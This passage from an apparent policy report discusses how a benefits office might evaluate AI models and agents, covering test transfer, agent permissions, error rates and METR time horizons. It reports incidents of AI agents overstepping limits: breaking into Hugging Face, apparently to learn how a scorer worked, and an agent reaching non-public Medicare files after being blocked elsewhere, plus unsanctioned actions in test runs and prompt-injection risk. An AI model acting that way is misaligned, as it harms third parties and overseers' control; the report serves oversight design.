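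The most common obstacle is that the model's tests cover different hazards from those the service poses. DualChem, a test Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISSI, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 frontier models averaged around 50 per cent accuracy, and that they usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous. If the office's model outperformed all the others and refused every harmful request, that would ease concerns about chemical weapons but would not prevent the service from wrongly refusing claims.

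A safeguard against one hazard can create another. Medical files mention overdoses, self-harm and violence, and a model trained to be careful with these subjects might refuse to summarise a file or leave out the most serious details. If 1 per cent of files describe an overdose and the model does this with one in 20 of those, 50 very ill people a year would get a blank or softened summary. The office should include such files in its own test, because a developer is unlikely to have checked for this problem.

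| Outside result | Version | Configuration | Hazard | Value to the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's scheming safety case | Matches only if the supplier uses Gemini 2.5 Pro | Use inside Google | Severe harm from covert behaviour | None for omitted letters |
| DualChem score | Matches if Scale tested the same version | Chemistry questions without claim files | Help with dangerous chemistry | A reason to test for refusals |
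| Developer's test for invented facts in long documents (hypothetical) | Same dated version | Similar files, different instructions | Same | Useful, with a short local test |
| Another benefits office's test of the same product (hypothetical) | Same | Same instructions, different scanner | Same | Strong, once the office has tested its scanner and caseworkers |

An office can use another agency's bad results even when their setups differ, because those results only have to justify another test. If the agency finds that an earlier version invents diagnoses when a page is blurred, the office has a reason to test for that even if its own version and instructions are different. Good results would replace a test, so they need to come from a much more similar setup.

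A developer that handles catastrophic risks well may be more likely to handle ordinary ones well, since both require good records and honest testing. But a developer's safety team has limited time and will reasonably look at weapons and sabotage before the layout of medical letters. The office can use strong evidence about the developer to choose between two suppliers whose summaries are equally good, but it should not test fewer claims because of that evidence.

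### The case for shared testing

Many agencies will use the same few frontier models, so it makes little sense for each to assess them from scratch. Vought already tells American agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance. Suppose 40 agencies use one model, and each needs 500 hours to test it for invented facts, refusals and obedience to instructions hidden in documents. The testing would take 20,000 hours in total. If a central team instead tested the model once in 2,000 hours, and each agency took 100 hours to confirm that the results held for its own configuration, the total would be 6,000 hours.

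A central team could also hire specialists that a benefits office can't afford, and a developer is more likely to give deep access to one trusted institute than to 40 agencies. The team could keep its test questions secret. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation and so has a stake, argues that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely available ones. The benefits office keeps its held-out claims from the supplier for much the same reason.

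But when every agency relies on a single test, they all share its mistakes. If each of the 40 agencies had a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious fault, 12 would miss it on average, and the others could warn them. If a better central team had a 10 per cent chance of missing it, the average would fall to four, but one time in ten all 40 agencies would rely on the same wrong result. The government can reduce this danger by publishing the central tests' methods and limits, keeping the questions themselves secret, and requiring agencies to report any local result that conflicts with the central one.

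CAISSI's recent troubles show another weakness of relying on a central team. If the team loses its director, its budget or its freedom to publish, every agency is left without evidence at once. The team's results also stop applying whenever a developer replaces a model. A central team also can't know that caseworkers at this office have 12 minutes for a file with medical evidence, or that the office's scanner drops the back page of a letter.

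Governments should test models centrally and leave each agency to test its own process. A central team could maintain a public register of dated model versions, listing the configurations it tested and the faults it found in each. A benefits office would check the register before signing a contract and again whenever the version changes.

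## AI agents that take actions

The benefits office's model has so far only written text for a caseworker, who signs the decision. If the office also lets it request records from hospitals and employers, write to claimants, and start payments, it becomes an AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to carry out a series of actions. A bad summary does no harm until a caseworker relies on it, but a letter or a payment takes effect as soon as the agent sends it. A reviewer therefore has to examine what the agent can do, as well as how well it reads a file.

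### Permissions, sequences and speed

| Action | Possible mistake | Can the office undo it? | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a record | Asks the wrong employer, who learns that the claimant is ill | No | Only bodies the claimant has named |
| Write to a claimant | Sends medical details to an old address | No | Standard letters without medical details |
| Start a payment | Pays too much | Usually, but the claimant may have spent it | Verified account and a maximum amount |
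| Stop a payment | Cuts off an eligible person | Only with back pay, after she has gone without | A caseworker decides |

A separate account would let the agent open only the claim it is working on, and the logs would record its actions under its own name. Giving it a caseworker's login would be the quickest way to connect it, but the agent could then open any of the 100,000 files, and its actions would be logged as the caseworker's.

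Permissions can also be more dangerous together than apart. An agent that can both read medical files and send letters can mail one claimant's diagnosis to another. Removing either permission would largely prevent this.

An agent's sequence of actions can be wrong even if the office permits each one. For example, the agent might give a claimant 14 days to send a consultant's report, ask the hospital for the same report, and close the claim on day 15 for lack of evidence, although the hospital usually takes 20 days to reply. A tester who checked each action separately could pass all three, so the office has to test whole claims from start to finish, including some in which a reply comes late or never.

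An agent's speed makes its mistakes harder to contain. Suppose policy staff load a faulty instruction at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and the agent works through a backlog at one claim a minute. By 9 a.m. on Monday it has handled 3,780 claims, about two weeks' work for the whole office. If the agent has to stop after every 400 claims until a caseworker checks a sample, the fault can affect at most 400 people before someone has a chance to notice it.

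Having caseworkers approve every action would be impractical. At 20 actions per claim, they would get two million requests a year. Approving these at 30 seconds each would take about 16,700 hours, while the office now uses about 10,000 caseworker hours for all its work. If caseworkers approved only the three actions per claim that are hardest to undo, this would take 2,500 hours, and they would be more likely to read what they approve.

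The agent may also deal with other agents, such as one that answers record requests for a hospital. If the office's agent requests "all records since May" and the hospital's agent sends only those that staff have already filed, the claim may go ahead with records missing and neither agent reporting a problem. A language model can also mistake a sentence in a letter for an instruction, so the reviewer should ask what stops a document in a claimant's file from changing what the agent does.

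### How errors add up

If each of *n* steps independently succeeds with probability *p*, a claim finishes without error with probability *pⁿ*. For 20 steps at 99 per cent each, that probability is about 82 per cent (0.99²⁰). About 18,200 of the office's 100,000 claims a year would therefore contain at least one error.

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
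| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.1% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

For 99 per cent of 20-step claims to finish without error, the agent could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps. Showing that it meets this standard would take about 6,000 trials of each kind of step, with no errors in any of them.

Real steps are seldom independent, so the true figure can be better or worse than 82 per cent. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all errors come from files with illegible handwriting, and that one claim in 100 goes wrong at all 20 steps and the other 99 at none. Each step still succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but 99 per cent of claims, rather than 82 per cent, finish without error. The errors in the remaining claims are serious, however, because the agent requests the wrong records, writes the wrong letter and pays the wrong amount.

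The actual figure can be worse if testers measured each step separately, with tidy inputs. By the fifteenth step, the agent is working from a long record of letters and replies and may overlook something in the middle. If the first ten steps each succeed 99 per cent of the time and the last ten each succeed 97 per cent of the time, 67 per cent of claims finish without error.

Some errors also do no harm because a later step corrects them. For example, the payment system might reject a mistyped account number. The office should therefore count errors and harm in completed claims, and use the multiplication only as a warning that a good score on each step is not enough.

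### METR's task horizons

The evaluator METR publishes the best-known measure of the length of task an AI agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time human experts typically need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR times people and tests agents on the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80 per cent.

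METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in both figures measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long an agent can run unattended, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The 2025 paper gave OpenAI's o3 model a 50 per cent horizon of around 110 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

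The 80 per cent horizon has grown at a similar rate from a much lower level. METR estimated that o1-preview, a 2024 model, had a horizon of about 20 minutes at 50 per cent and three to five minutes at 80 per cent. If the same ratio held for a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50 per cent, its 80 per cent horizon would be roughly six to nine hours.

METR warns against reading the numbers too closely. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*), and a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026, METR added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The results also depend on how METR analyses the data. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had reduced recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to a fifth.

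### Why a horizon is not a safety threshold

Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI progress, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 per cent bar does not address reliability at all. His objection holds for public services, and an 80 per cent bar is hardly better, for the same reason that an 80 per cent pass mark is too low for benefit summaries.

METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. METR's logistic curve gives a rough estimate. On this curve, the log-odds of success fall in proportion to the logarithm of the task's length, and they are 0 at 50 per cent, 1.39 at 80 per cent and 4.60 at 99 per cent. If a model's 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, its 99 per cent horizon is shorter than its 50 per cent horizon by a factor of 5 to the power of 4.60/1.39,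 or about 200. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would then have a 99 per cent horizon of about 12 minutes. The curve is least reliable at that end, so the 12-minute figure is an extrapolation rather than a measurement, but a model that can finish a week's work half the time may still be unreliable on a 15-minute task.

Failures also concentrate in certain tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would not help with the tasks it always fails. At a benefits office, those might be claims from people with several employers or rare illnesses, who would lose out every time.

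METR's tasks differ from casework. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites differences that METR itself lists: software scores every task, no task involves other autonomous agents, and very few penalise mistakes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR included tasks that call for judgement in its November update, and that its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

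Agents can succeed at real work much less often than their time horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. OpenAI's tasks and scoring differ from METR's, so the comparison isn't exact, but an agency should expect its own figures to differ from METR's too.

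The benefits office also can't use a horizon to decide which permissions are safe. Stopping a payment takes a caseworker perhaps ten seconds, so it is well within any current model's horizon, but it can leave a sick person without money for rent. A longer horizon might even increase the risk, because a more capable agent can do more things nobody asked for.

### Agents that went beyond their task

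In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for information on how the test's scorer worked.

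A benefits agent would have very different tasks and tools from the agents in the Hugging Face case. But an office might run one agent to prepare payments and another to check them, and assume the two are separate because nobody has connected them. After that case, a reviewer should ask for evidence that they are separate.

OpenAI then built a test of whether an agent goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Both figures come from the developer, GPT-6 Astra may have recognised that it was being tested, and its zero result means little without the number of trials.

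The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs of AI agents (about 8 per cent). The agents were not working for a public service, so the rate applies only to the models, tasks and safeguards tested. The unsanctioned actions were ones that nobody had authorised, and were not necessarily harmful.

The 19 unauthorised actions occurred in only ten of the 122 runs. If they had been spread at random, about 18 runs would have contained at least one. This suggests that an agent that has taken one unauthorised action is more likely to take another in the same run. The benefits office therefore has a reason to suspend an agent's work on a claim after the first such action, instead of blocking that action and letting the agent continue.

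### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

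OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. They reported the breach to the government on 10 September, 83 days after it happened, by emailing a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Agency staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

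Australia's rules on government AI could not have prevented this, and neither could a ban on AI within the agency, because both cover only the AI that an agency itself uses. Services Australia had not deployed the agent, so it had no use case to rate, no impact assessment to write, and nothing to refer to the federal AI Review Committee.

The benefits office has the same gap, because outside agents can reach its claims website, its email and perhaps its telephone line, however carefully it controls its own agent. It needs to secure its public systems and keep their logs long enough to investigate a breach. If the office deletes its website logs after 60 days and hears about a breach after 83, it can't check what the intruder took. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs would not help, because it does not cover ordinary websites.

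The office should not block every outside agent, because a claimant who is too ill to fill in a form may reasonably have an agent do it. The office should decide how to verify that an agent acts for a claimant, and what the agent may do. Reading the status of her claim carries much less risk than changing the bank account that receives her money.

The Australian government plans to pass a law in 2027 requiring AI developers to report incidents. This could shorten a delay like the one between August and September, but it would do less about the weeks before that, when neither OpenAI nor the government seems to have noticed the incident.

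### Rules and standards for agents

Governments have started to write guidance specifically for agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools, data and freedom to act before launch, and to give it an identity traceable to a responsible person or department. It also recommends that people approve the most consequential actions, and that staff monitor the agent and be able to take it offline.

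New South Wales has issued guidance on AI agents for its government agencies. Agents also go through the state's ordinary AI assessment and, like any other system, must go to the state's review committee if they are rated high or critical.

In the United States, NIST announced an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and authorise and record their actions. These projects are meant to develop standards and do not bind any agency, while Vought's memorandum is binding on federal agencies but covers high-impact AI in general rather than agents specifically.

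| Control | Where it appears | What the benefits office could show a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Singapore's framework; NIST's concept paper | A separate account for each agent, with a named official who answers for it |
| Limited permissions | Singapore's framework; NIST's concept paper | A list of allowed actions, recipients and amounts |
| Logging | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems; NIST's concept paper | Every action, the information behind it, and who approved it |
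| Shutdown | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems; Singapore's framework | The result of a drill in which a duty manager stopped the agent |

A shutdown can do harm if it leaves work half done. Suppose the agent has 500 claims open when the manager stops it, and in 60 of them it has told the claimant to expect money but has not started the payment. Without a list of those 60, the office will learn about them when claimants call to ask where their money is. The shutdown drill should test whether the agent stops and whether caseworkers can take over its open claims.

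### Whether ordinary access controls are enough

Many security engineers would say an agent is just another user. Organisations have long limited what users can open, capped what they can spend, required a second signature and logged what they do. These controls work whether the user is careless, dishonest or a piece of software, so nobody has to understand the agent's reasoning. If a payment system accepts only verified accounts and amounts below A$2,000, no agent can use it to send A$50,000 to an unverified account. The Medicare case partly supports this view, since a portal that kept its non-public files secure would have kept out both people and agents.

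The main weakness of this position is that access controls determine whether an action is allowed, not whether it is right. If the agent starts 80,000 payments a year and gets 0.5 per cent of the amounts wrong, it pays 400 people too much or too little, always from the correct account and within its limit. The closure on day 15 would also pass every access check. The office can find such mistakes only by testing and sampling completed claims.

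An agent may also respond to a refused request differently than a clerk would. A clerk who can't open a file will usually ask a colleague or give up, partly because she could lose her job for trying to get around the restriction. After another government body's controls kept OpenAI's agent from getting non-public data, the agent went on to the Medicare portal, whose controls failed. An office therefore has to secure everything its agent can reach, including old systems that were tolerably safe only because no employee had a reason to probe them.

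Reviewers should still check access controls first, because these limit how bad the worst outcome can be and take much less time to test than an agent's judgement. The review body can then approve other permissions one at a time, as evidence from completed claims builds up. The benefits office might begin by letting the agent request records, allow it to send standard letters after six months of good results, and later let it make payments up to a low limit. Only a caseworker should be able to stop a payment, because a claimant who loses her income by mistake may have nothing to live on while the office corrects the error.
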